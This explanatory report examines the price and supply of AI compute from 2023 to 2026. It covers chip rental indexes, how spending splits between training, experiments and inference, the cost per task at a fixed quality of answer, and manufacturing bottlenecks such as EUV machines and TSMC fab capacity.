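# Compute scarcity and compute abundance in forecasts of AI progress

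## What compute is and what "scarce" and "abundant" mean

Compute is the computing work available to the people who build and run AI systems. Developers get it by buying specialised chips or renting them by the hour. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability has to make assumptions about how much compute will exist, what it will cost and who will be able to buy it.

Forecasters disagree on all three. Some expect that as AI becomes more useful, buyers will bid up the price of chips and electricity until compute costs several times what it does now. Others expect new factories, better chips and more efficient models to make compute plentiful. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "the price of compute" can mean several things that move in different directions.

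### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

Computer scientists count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Training or running an AI model takes an enormous number of operations, most of which do not depend on one another's results, so developers use AI chips, which perform thousands of them at once. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

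Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual yardstick. At its peak it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, and engineers call the fraction of the peak that it achieves its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars like this:

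cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware and spending, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 350 million H100-hours, or 100,000 H100s running for about 145 days. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $700 million, or twice that at 20% utilisation.

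Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) defines the unit as the processing performance of one H100, so a chip with 2.5 times that performance counts as 2.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from roughly 100,000 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

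The unit measures arithmetic, which is not always what limits a chip's speed. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this stage and finds that chips spend most of it waiting for data from memory. A fleet's capacity to run models can therefore grow at a different rate from its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the institute's findings, gives one year's growth as 4.6 times for capacity to run AI agents and 2.6 times for computing capacity.

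### What developers use compute for

AI developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute is used to make a model, though in most published figures the term covers only the final run, which produces the version customers get. Experiment compute is used to work out how to do that run, and includes small-scale trials, tests of new methods, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

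Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spreads over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. Outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI grouped the two as $5 billion of research and development (R&D). It estimated that the final training runs of the released models cost about $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion or so, about two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending, went to everything else in R&D.

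These numbers are uncertain. They come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter, and "experiments" is whatever remains after subtracting the final runs. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is under a quarter of the R&D total, so the finding would hold even if the estimate were far off. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs took 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai) of R&D compute spending. All these shares are in dollars. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is probably lower.

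Inference has since taken a larger share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, though it used a figure of 40% for inference in a separate analysis of OpenAI's profitability. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a 60:40 split. None of these estimates divides R&D into experiments and final training runs, so the 2024 breakdown remains the most detailed for a leading developer.

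OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over the same period, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a forecaster who followed only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI needed less compute.

### Four quantities that people call the price of compute

The chip-hour price is the cost of renting one AI chip for one hour. Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys, measured in FLOP per dollar. The price at fixed capability is what a user pays for a result of a given quality, whatever model or chip supplies it. Total spending is the full amount paid for compute.

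The price of renting compute can rise while the cost of doing a task with it falls. Suppose a company rents H100s and runs them at 40% utilisation to do a task of fixed difficulty. If the rent later rises by half but a better model does the task in a fifth of the time, the rental cost of the task falls by 70%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour price | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Price-performance (FLOP per dollar) | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
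| Chip time per task | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Price at fixed capability (per task) | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Tasks bought | 1 million | 10 million |
| Total spending | $1 million | $3 million |

In the same year, the same company had a 50% rise that people can cite as evidence of scarcity and a 70% fall that they can cite as evidence of abundance.

Price-performance fell in the example because the company kept the same chip. If it had switched to a chip that was 2.5 times as fast and rented for $4 an hour, it would have paid twice as much per hour but got 25% more computation per dollar. Something like this has happened with each generation of hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016, at $5,700, with the H100 of 2022, at $34,000. The H100 cost six times as much but provided seventeen times the computation per dollar. These are purchase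 prices for bare chips. Servers, networking and buildings add substantially to the capital cost, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Rents can also diverge from purchase prices, because when chips are short, owners can charge more per hour without having paid more for the chips.

The fivefold efficiency gain in the table is modest by recent standards. Epoch AI reports that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. A single rate at which AI gets cheaper therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the task.

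Total spending is the weakest evidence of the four. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Spending could have risen because compute became more expensive, or because it became cheaper and the company bought far more of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) favors the second explanation and calls it a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal.

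### Scarcity and abundance

In this report, compute is scarce when buyers want more of it at current prices than suppliers can deliver. Either the price then rises until some buyers drop out, or sellers hold the price and ration compute by capping each customer's use, keeping waiting lists, or giving priority to customers who sign long contracts. Economists would call this a shortage. A high enough price ends the shortage but leaves compute more expensive than before. A forecast of lasting scarcity is therefore a forecast that demand will keep growing faster than supply, pushing the price up repeatedly.

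Whether compute is scarce depends on demand as well as supply. Suppose suppliers offer 100 units at $2 and buyers want 100. A year later suppliers offer 300 units at that price, but buyers want 500. Compute has become scarce even though supply has tripled. The recent record looks similar. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but in May 2026 it described supply as tight, with chip-hour prices up about 30% since the start of the year.

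Demand "at current prices" is hard to observe, however. Epoch AI compares growth in the world's inference capacity, about 3.4 times a year, with growth in the number of tokens that AI companies process, about tenfold a year. If both rates held, demand that started at a quarter of supply would overtake it in about fifteen months. But token counts measure what people used while prices for any given quality were falling. Some of the tenfold growth came from people buying more because tokens got cheaper, and that part would shrink if prices rose. Epoch AI calls its proxies imperfect and does not know how large the models processing those tokens are.

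Compute is abundant when suppliers can deliver, at current prices, at least as much as buyers want. Prices then fall or chips sit idle. *From Scarcity To Abundance*, by the venture capital firm Madrona, cites the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. Companies raised hundreds of billions of dollars to control scarce bandwidth, several went bankrupt, and others bought their fibre for a small fraction of its cost. The example shows that a glut can follow a shortage within a few years, but not whether chips would follow the same course.

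Abundant compute can be cheap, but it still costs money to run. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI's fleet had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that density, operating expenses come to a little over 11 cents per H100-equivalent hour if the chips run constantly. Even an owner who got the data centre for nothing, as buyers of bankrupt companies' fibre nearly did, would have to charge about that much to keep it running.

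Compute can become more expensive without its price rising without limit. A firm that earns $5 from an hour of chip time will not pay $6 for it. Higher prices also push users towards smaller models and give suppliers a reason to build more capacity. A rise in rent from $2 to $6 an hour is large even if the rent then stays at $6, but a forecaster who expects it to keep rising indefinitely must also assume that the value of what compute produces will keep rising.

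Compute can be scarce for some buyers while it is abundant for others. If compute runs short, Epoch AI expects access to the most capable models to become more expensive, while everyday users shift to smaller models that quickly catch up with today's best. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a developer with enough money can outbid others for chips and, for some years, increase its compute faster than the world's total grows.

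### Effective compute, time horizons and timelines

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less compute. An early measurement, which *Transformative AI and Compute* cites, found that for a standard image-recognition test the compute needed halved every 16 months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The same essay breaks it into three factors:

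effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer doubles its spending in a year, chips give 1.3 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 7.8 times (2 × 1.3 × 3). If a shortage also doubles what the developer pays for each hour on those same chips, computation per dollar falls to 0.65 times its starting level, and effective compute grows 3.9 times. Progress slows but continues, provided that spending and algorithmic efficiency still grow as much.

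A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as a probability for each year. In a model drafted in 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, and then the year when a developer could afford that much. If compute is more expensive, that year comes later, unless developers spend more or algorithms improve enough to compensate.

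## What compute has cost from 2023 to 2026

A one-year contract for an H100 cost about $3 per chip-hour in 2023. By October 2025 it cost $1.70, and by April 2026 it was back up to about $2.40. These figures come from a research firm's surveys, since there is no official price for renting an AI chip. Other companies collect price lists or record completed deals. Estimates for the same chip in the same month can differ by a factor of two or more, largely because the sources measure different kinds of rental.

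### H100 rents up to early 2026

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked rents since 2023. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives two sets of prices for the H100. The composite index averages prices across the cloud market, giving extra weight to the largest cloud companies. The one-year contract prices are the middle half of what the firm finds in its surveys. In dollars per chip-hour:

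| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not given | 2.10–2.70 |

The gap between the columns explains why sources disagree about what an H100 cost in 2023. Rents on the composite index started at $6.62 an hour and fell 57% by October 2025, while rents on one-year contracts started at about $3 and fell 43%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that most rentals run for six months or longer, so the contract figure is the better guide to what most compute cost.

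The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Until late 2025, most people in the market had expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer and more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. The composite index hardly moved from October to March, even though SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip.

### On-demand, spot and contract prices

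A customer who rents on demand pays a posted hourly price and can leave at any time. Providers rarely change that price. When demand rises, their available chips get rented out first, and they raise the price only once they are confident that customers will pay more. Posted prices therefore tend to lag behind shortages, and a forecaster who watched only the composite index in early 2026 would have missed the shortage at that time.

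"Spot" has two meanings. Cloud companies use it for spare capacity that they sell at a discount and can take back at short notice. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compared listings from the same provider for the same chip and found a typical discount of about 46% in November 2026, except on the oldest chips, where it was larger. Data firms and journalists also use "spot" for the going rate on any short rental, which need not be discounted.

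Contracts run from a few months to five years, and customers typically pay about a quarter in advance. AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more. Each contract fixes the price at signing, so a rise in spot prices increases a developer's average costs gradually, as old contracts expire and new ones replace them. A developer that signed for three years at $3 in 2023 was overpaying by 2025, while one that signed at $1.70 in October 2025 has had cheap compute since.

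Short rentals can cost much more per hour than long ones. In November 2026 Sarı found that the median posted price for a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 reserved. For the H100, the medians were $3.92 and $3.26. Different providers publish the two kinds of price, so these gaps only approximate the discount a customer would get for committing to a long rental.

### The rise through 2026

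Two newer firms, Silicon Data and Ornn, publish price indexes for chip rentals. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes Silicon Data as a pure data business, whereas Ornn also brokers rentals. The crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led an investment round in Ornn, and a16z has since used Ornn's data to argue that demand for compute is strong. Ornn and a16z both have an interest in how people read the data, though that doesn't make it wrong.

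Short-term rents fell in early 2026. Ornn's price for the B200, the main Blackwell chip, was down to $2.31 an hour in early March. It then more than doubled to $4.95 by late April, according to *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* by Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist. Tunguz also reports the price gap between the B200 and the H200, an H100 with more memory. Subtracting that gap puts the H200 at about $2.03 in early March and $3.15 in late April.

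The early dip is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' account of the same weeks, when contract prices were climbing and customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon. Ornn's index may have measured a small pool of leftover capacity that large buyers could not use. A "spot price" for the B200 in March 2026 could be anywhere from about $2 to $14 an hour.

The indexes also differ in how smoothly prices moved. In late May, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide that favours Silicon Data. A price estimate taken from Ornn's peak would have been about 20% above the index's level soon afterwards.

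*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites Silicon Data figures showing that rent for the H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August, and rent for the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Rents for the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, also rose.

Press accounts of a16z's October figures conflict. According to Asianet Newsable, rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200, about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000 (a workstation chip) and 35% for the H100. A second iXBT article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives rises of 143%, 111%, 73% and 54% for the same chips, in the same order, and 9% for the A100.

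The second set is probably a misreading. Asianet Newsable reports a separate a16z finding that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value in a straight line over six years, and 9% and 143% are also the lowest and highest of iXBT's numbers. Because that line falls over time, a rent can be well above it without having risen much.

This is not certain. If a16z had started its line from January's prices, every chip would be further above the line than above its January price. The H200 and B200 figures show the opposite, so a16z must have started the line somewhere else, perhaps at each chip's launch. Other H100 data do not settle the question. A rise from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 is about 50%, but an index of completed rentals was only $2.74 in mid-October, which would make the rise about 40%. In both accounts, rents for all five chips had risen, and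 by far more for the H200 than for the H100.

Posted prices also differ from the prices of completed deals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour in the same week that the index of completed rentals stood at $2.74. Posted prices then kept rising. The table compares Sarı's November medians with the August medians from the same index, which Akash Network (2026), a seller of computing capacity, reproduced.

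| Chip | August 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.38 | $3.92 | +16% |
| H200 | $4.47 | $4.61 | +3% |
| B200 | $6.22 | $7.99 | +28% |
| B300 | $7.98 | $9.32 | +17% |

The A100's median price in November was $1.94. The set of providers changed slightly between the two dates, which may account for some of the price change.

Sellers have made stronger claims. The chief executive of Crusoe, a data centre company, said in October 2026 that the A100 and the H100 both now rent for more than when they were new, 고 reported for the Korean news agency Newspim. There is little support for this in the public record on the H100. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023, and neither April's contract prices nor the prices of October's completed rentals were clearly above that range. The claim holds if one compares today's on-demand prices with 2023's contract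 prices, but those are different products.

### What Google pays SpaceX

Large AI developers need thousands of chips in one place, joined by fast networks and secure enough to hold their models, and that kind of compute has its own price. Dwarkesh (2026), a podcaster who writes about the economics of AI, cites a reported deal in which Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, Blackwell chips that Nvidia sells in tightly connected racks.

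The payment works out to $8,182 per chip per month, or about $11.20 per chip-hour, since a month has about 730 hours. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, puts the payment at $920 million, which would make the hourly price about $11.50. Both prices assume that SpaceX has delivered all the chips and that the payment covers only their use.

Dwarkesh calls Google's price roughly twice the spot price, which matches Silicon Data's figure of $5.50 to $5.80 for the B200 in August. The ratio is lower with other benchmarks. Google's price was 1.8 times the median posted price of a B200 that month and 1.4 times that of a B300, which is the closer match for a GB300. By 20 October, Ornn's B200 price had reached $8.77, and Google's price was about 1.3 times that.

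SpaceX's filings suggest a much lower average. Tunguz, in *How Large is the AI Circle?*, infers a negotiated price of $5.27 per chip-hour from SpaceX's share prospectus and actual revenue of $2.44 per chip-hour from its third-quarter results. SpaceX also rents out older H200s, and its fleet-wide average could include chips that earn nothing from outside customers, which could explain the gap. Even so, the Google deal is not a reliable guide to what SpaceX charges in general.

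Google also did not pay more than SpaceX's small customers. SpaceX had been quoting $15 to $15.50 an hour for small, short-term Blackwell clusters, and in late November it cut the quote to between $10 and $12. Some reports described the cut as a sign of weakening demand. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research instead argued that SpaceX was bringing small customers close to the rates Anthropic and Google already had. Google's rate of $11.20 is within the new range, which is consistent with their argument.

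There were other signs that month that prices were turning down. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. SpaceX was looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s, at around $5 an hour each for delivery in early 2027. Ornn's price for completed H200 rentals at the time was $6.53. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper and that large, well-connected clusters were getting more expensive. He may be right, but his company is renting out large clusters and he gave no figures. Even at $5 an hour, an H200 would rent for more than twice its price in early March.

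### The price of chips and memory

Buying hardware also became more expensive. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips at negotiated prices, so the clearest public example is a workstation chip, the RTX PRO 6000. The New Indian Express reports that it cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, $13,250 earlier in 2026, and $16,000 in the latest listing, an increase of 87% since launch. The price rose 21% between the last two figures, while a16z reported that the chip's rent rose 65% in the year to October. The dates do not line up exactly, but rents seem to have risen faster than the purchase price.

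Much of the increase in hardware costs came from memory. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis put contract prices for two common types of server memory at four and five times their level a year earlier. In June, *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026), from the investment firm Apollo, put spot prices for ordinary memory at about eight times their level in early 2025. The price of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, had risen much less. In August, Tunguz (2026) reported a 20% increase for the current generation and a forecast that the price of the next would double.

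According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped projects as a result. Buyers who paid the higher prices got no additional computation for the extra money.

### Computation per dollar

Computation per dollar rose seventeenfold between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its H100 of 2022, or about 60% a year. Part of that gain came from adding circuits built for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses, an improvement Nvidia can make only once.

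Compute became more expensive in 2026 for anyone renting the same chip, reversing the earlier trend. At 40% utilisation, a dollar spent on a one-year H100 contract bought about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in October 2025 and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ in March 2026, a fall of 28%.

Newer chips did not fully offset the rise in rental prices. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. At August's posted prices it cost 1.84 times as much to rent, so it gave about 25% more computation per dollar. By November buyers had bid its price up to 2.04 times that of an H100, which cut the advantage to about 13% and gave most of the value of the extra speed to the chip's owner. A customer who rented H100s in August and switched to B200s in November would have got slightly less computation per dollar after the switch.

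### The price of a fixed quality of answer

By contrast, AI models became much cheaper to use. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing, calculates that the price of text of the quality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens in three years. That is a factor of 10 a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of computing, estimated in November 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

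These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A price per token ignores how many tokens the model uses. If a user can tell when an answer is wrong and simply tries again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then on average:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each completed task costs $0.40 on average. A newer model charges $2 per million tokens but reasons at length, using 200,000 tokens per attempt, and succeeds 80% of the time. Each completed task costs $0.50 on average, 25% more than before, even though the price per token has fallen 80%.

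Apollo estimates that AI agents, which plan, use tools and check their own work, can use 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot request, far more than the tenfold increase in this example. Many of those tokens go to harder tasks that the older model could not have done, so a higher bill does not always mean a higher price for the same work. Still, a business's AI bill can rise while token prices fall. Better software around the model can reduce that bill. In *How GPU Prices Can Double While AI Gets Cheaper*, Tunguz cites Berkeley research in which such software cut the cost of the same result by 71%.

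The choice of model matters just as much. Studies of price at fixed capability usually follow the cheapest model that reaches a given level, which can cost far less than the others. In autumn 2026 three leading models had the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, but Tunguz found that their average cost per task ranged from $1.99 to $7.63. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest open-weight model of a given quality, which anyone can download and run, completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Customers who switch to the cheapest adequate model every few months get the whole price decline, while those who stay with a single supplier may get very little of it.

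The starting point affects the estimate too. When a capability is new, only one or two expensive models have it, and the price can drop steeply as soon as competitors catch up. A study that covers mainly those first months will find a faster decline than one that covers several years. Small models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than on real work, in which case the price of a benchmark score would fall faster than the price of useful results.

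The price of the best available model has not followed that trend. Wing puts OpenAI's flagship price at $30 per million tokens at first, then $1.25, then about $5 for GPT-5.5. Each price was for a better model than the last, so these figures are little evidence of how the price of a fixed capability has changed. They do show that a customer who always wants the best model cannot count on paying less each year.

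Answers could become cheaper even as chip rents rose, because each chip produced far more per hour. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips running leading models in 2026 could generate 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation had a year earlier, thanks to better software and hardware. Renting a B200 in October 2026 cost 3.1 times as much per hour as renting an H100 a year earlier, based on Ornn's price for the B200 and SemiAnalysis' composite price for the H100. If the 30-fold gain applied in full, the cost per token would have fallen by about 90%, and even a fivefold gain would have cut it by 38%.

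By 2026, an hour on a chip had become more expensive, but an answer of a given quality had generally become cheaper. The exceptions are jobs whose output per chip-hour rose less than about threefold, and jobs whose newer models use enough extra tokens to cancel the gain.

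## How fast chips and power can be added

The compute available to leading AI developers has been growing about threefold a year. Dwarkesh attributes the growth to better chips, new factories, and AI taking a larger share of advanced chip production from phones and computers. AI's share will be close to 100% by the end of 2027, so it can't rise much further. If nothing replaces this source of growth, compute will grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold.

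Suppliers can add capacity, but some of the steps take years, and the slowest are in chip manufacturing.

### From lithography machines to running servers

A factory called a fab makes AI chips by building up circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest layers require a machine that prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only large-scale maker of these machines. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips. Other companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and the finished chips go into a data centre that needs its own supply of electricity.

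The times below come from Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, its 2024 study of scaling limits, and Dwarkesh's March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis.

| Step | How long expansion takes |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | 12–18 months from order to delivery |
| Upgrading an existing fab | About 2 years |
| New advanced fab | 2–3 years to build, 4–5 including permits and other delays |
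| High-bandwidth memory | As for fabs, once existing plants are full |
| Packaging | TSMC planned to more than double its capacity during 2024 |
| Data centre | 8 months to 2 years, and 2–3 years for the largest |
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the US grid | About 5 years on average |
| New transmission line | About 10 years |

ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year and sells them for $300 million to $400 million each. Patel expects it to make 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with an aggressive expansion. Each machine needs about 18 nearly flawless curved mirrors, mainly from the German firm Carl Zeiss, and a light source that hits each falling droplet of tin three times with a laser. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make the mirrors. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes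 it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes months.

Patel also works out how many machines AI needs. One gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, takes about 55,000 wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 made with its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

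passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds the number of EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year to 3.5. He expects chipmakers to have about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. In 2026 the industry is adding 20 to 30 gigawatts. The supply of EUV machines therefore allows several years of growth, but only if AI chips take machine time from other products. Patel expects ASML's output to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029. He ignores improvements in the machines' speed, so the actual limit is probably somewhat higher.

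The three and a half ASML lithography machines needed to supply a data centre costing about $50 billion cost about $1.2 billion. AI companies could therefore pay ASML several times as much without greatly changing the price of compute, but ASML and its suppliers would still need years to train people and expand their plants.

Fabs currently limit how fast compute can be added. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain that TSMC has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area where the machines stand. It has to build more cleanrooms before it can install more equipment, and they expect it to fall short of demand for two years. In the meantime, TSMC is moving some production steps to other fabs and running its 3-nanometre lines beyond their rated capacity.

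TSMC invested cautiously after the AI boom began in late 2022, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that the company refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips, and that its most advanced lines could meet only about a third of demand. New 2-nanometre lines in Japan and 3-nanometre lines in Arizona will not start until 2027. TSMC has reason to be cautious, since it would be left with idle factories if AI spending collapsed.

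Later reports describe more output but a continuing shortage. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, put 3-nanometre production at up to 175,000 wafers a month in June. The same month, Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, described an unprecedented expansion plan in which several fabs start 2-nanometre production. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both processes were still in short supply in September.

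Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023. TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity quickly, and Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that the shortage was easing, partly because other companies can do some of the work. Chen still found packaging in short supply in September. The two accounts are compatible, because TSMC has no reason to build much more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill.

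### Where the threefold growth comes from

Dwarkesh multiplies three yearly rates:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new fabs) × 1.8 (AI's rising share of wafers) ≈ 3.0

Without the last factor, growth is 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68. A tenfold increase then takes 4.4 years instead of 2.1.

The 1.4-fold yearly gain from better chips fits the usual measures. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the long-run gain in performance per dollar at 1.3 times a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B100 is 1.7 times as fast as the H100, which came out about a year and a half earlier at a fairly similar price. That works out to a gain of 1.42 times a year.

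When wafers are scarce, however, performance per wafer matters more than performance per dollar. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, but it contains two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so it is only about 1.15 times as fast per piece. Both chips use the same generation of manufacturing process. Most of Nvidia's improvement came from other changes, including faster links between chips and arithmetic with fewer bits. These can make a large difference. Patel says that Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times as fast as the H100's generation at a given response speed. The 1.4 figure could therefore be too high for raw arithmetic and far too low for running models.

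The 1.2 for new fabs agrees with the supply of EUV machines. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of them at the start of 2026, and reaching 700 by the end of 2030 would take growth of 18% to 23% a year. This is not an independent test, because Dwarkesh had interviewed Patel before publishing his breakdown. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected the output of advanced wafers to grow 5% to 20% a year, and found that TSMC's total capacity had grown only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. Compared with those rates, 1.2 looks a little optimistic.

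TSMC's sales are growing much faster. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in dollars is on course to rise 44% in 2026. Revenue also rises when TSMC charges more or sells a larger share of expensive wafers, so the number of wafers is probably growing more slowly.

### When AI's share of wafers stops rising

The factor of 1.8 is too high for 2027. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, an increase of about 1.45 times. Another 1.8-fold rise from 60% would bring the share to 108%. With a factor of 1.45, compute production grows about 2.4 times in 2027. After that, using all the remaining 3-nanometre wafers for AI chips would add only a one-time gain of 16%.

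Not much wafer capacity is left to shift from phones to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate phone makers' use of 3-nanometre wafers at 437,000 in 2026. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, those wafers would supply about 8 gigawatts of Rubin chips. A quarter of them would be enough for about 700,000 chips, if buyers could also get the memory and packaging.

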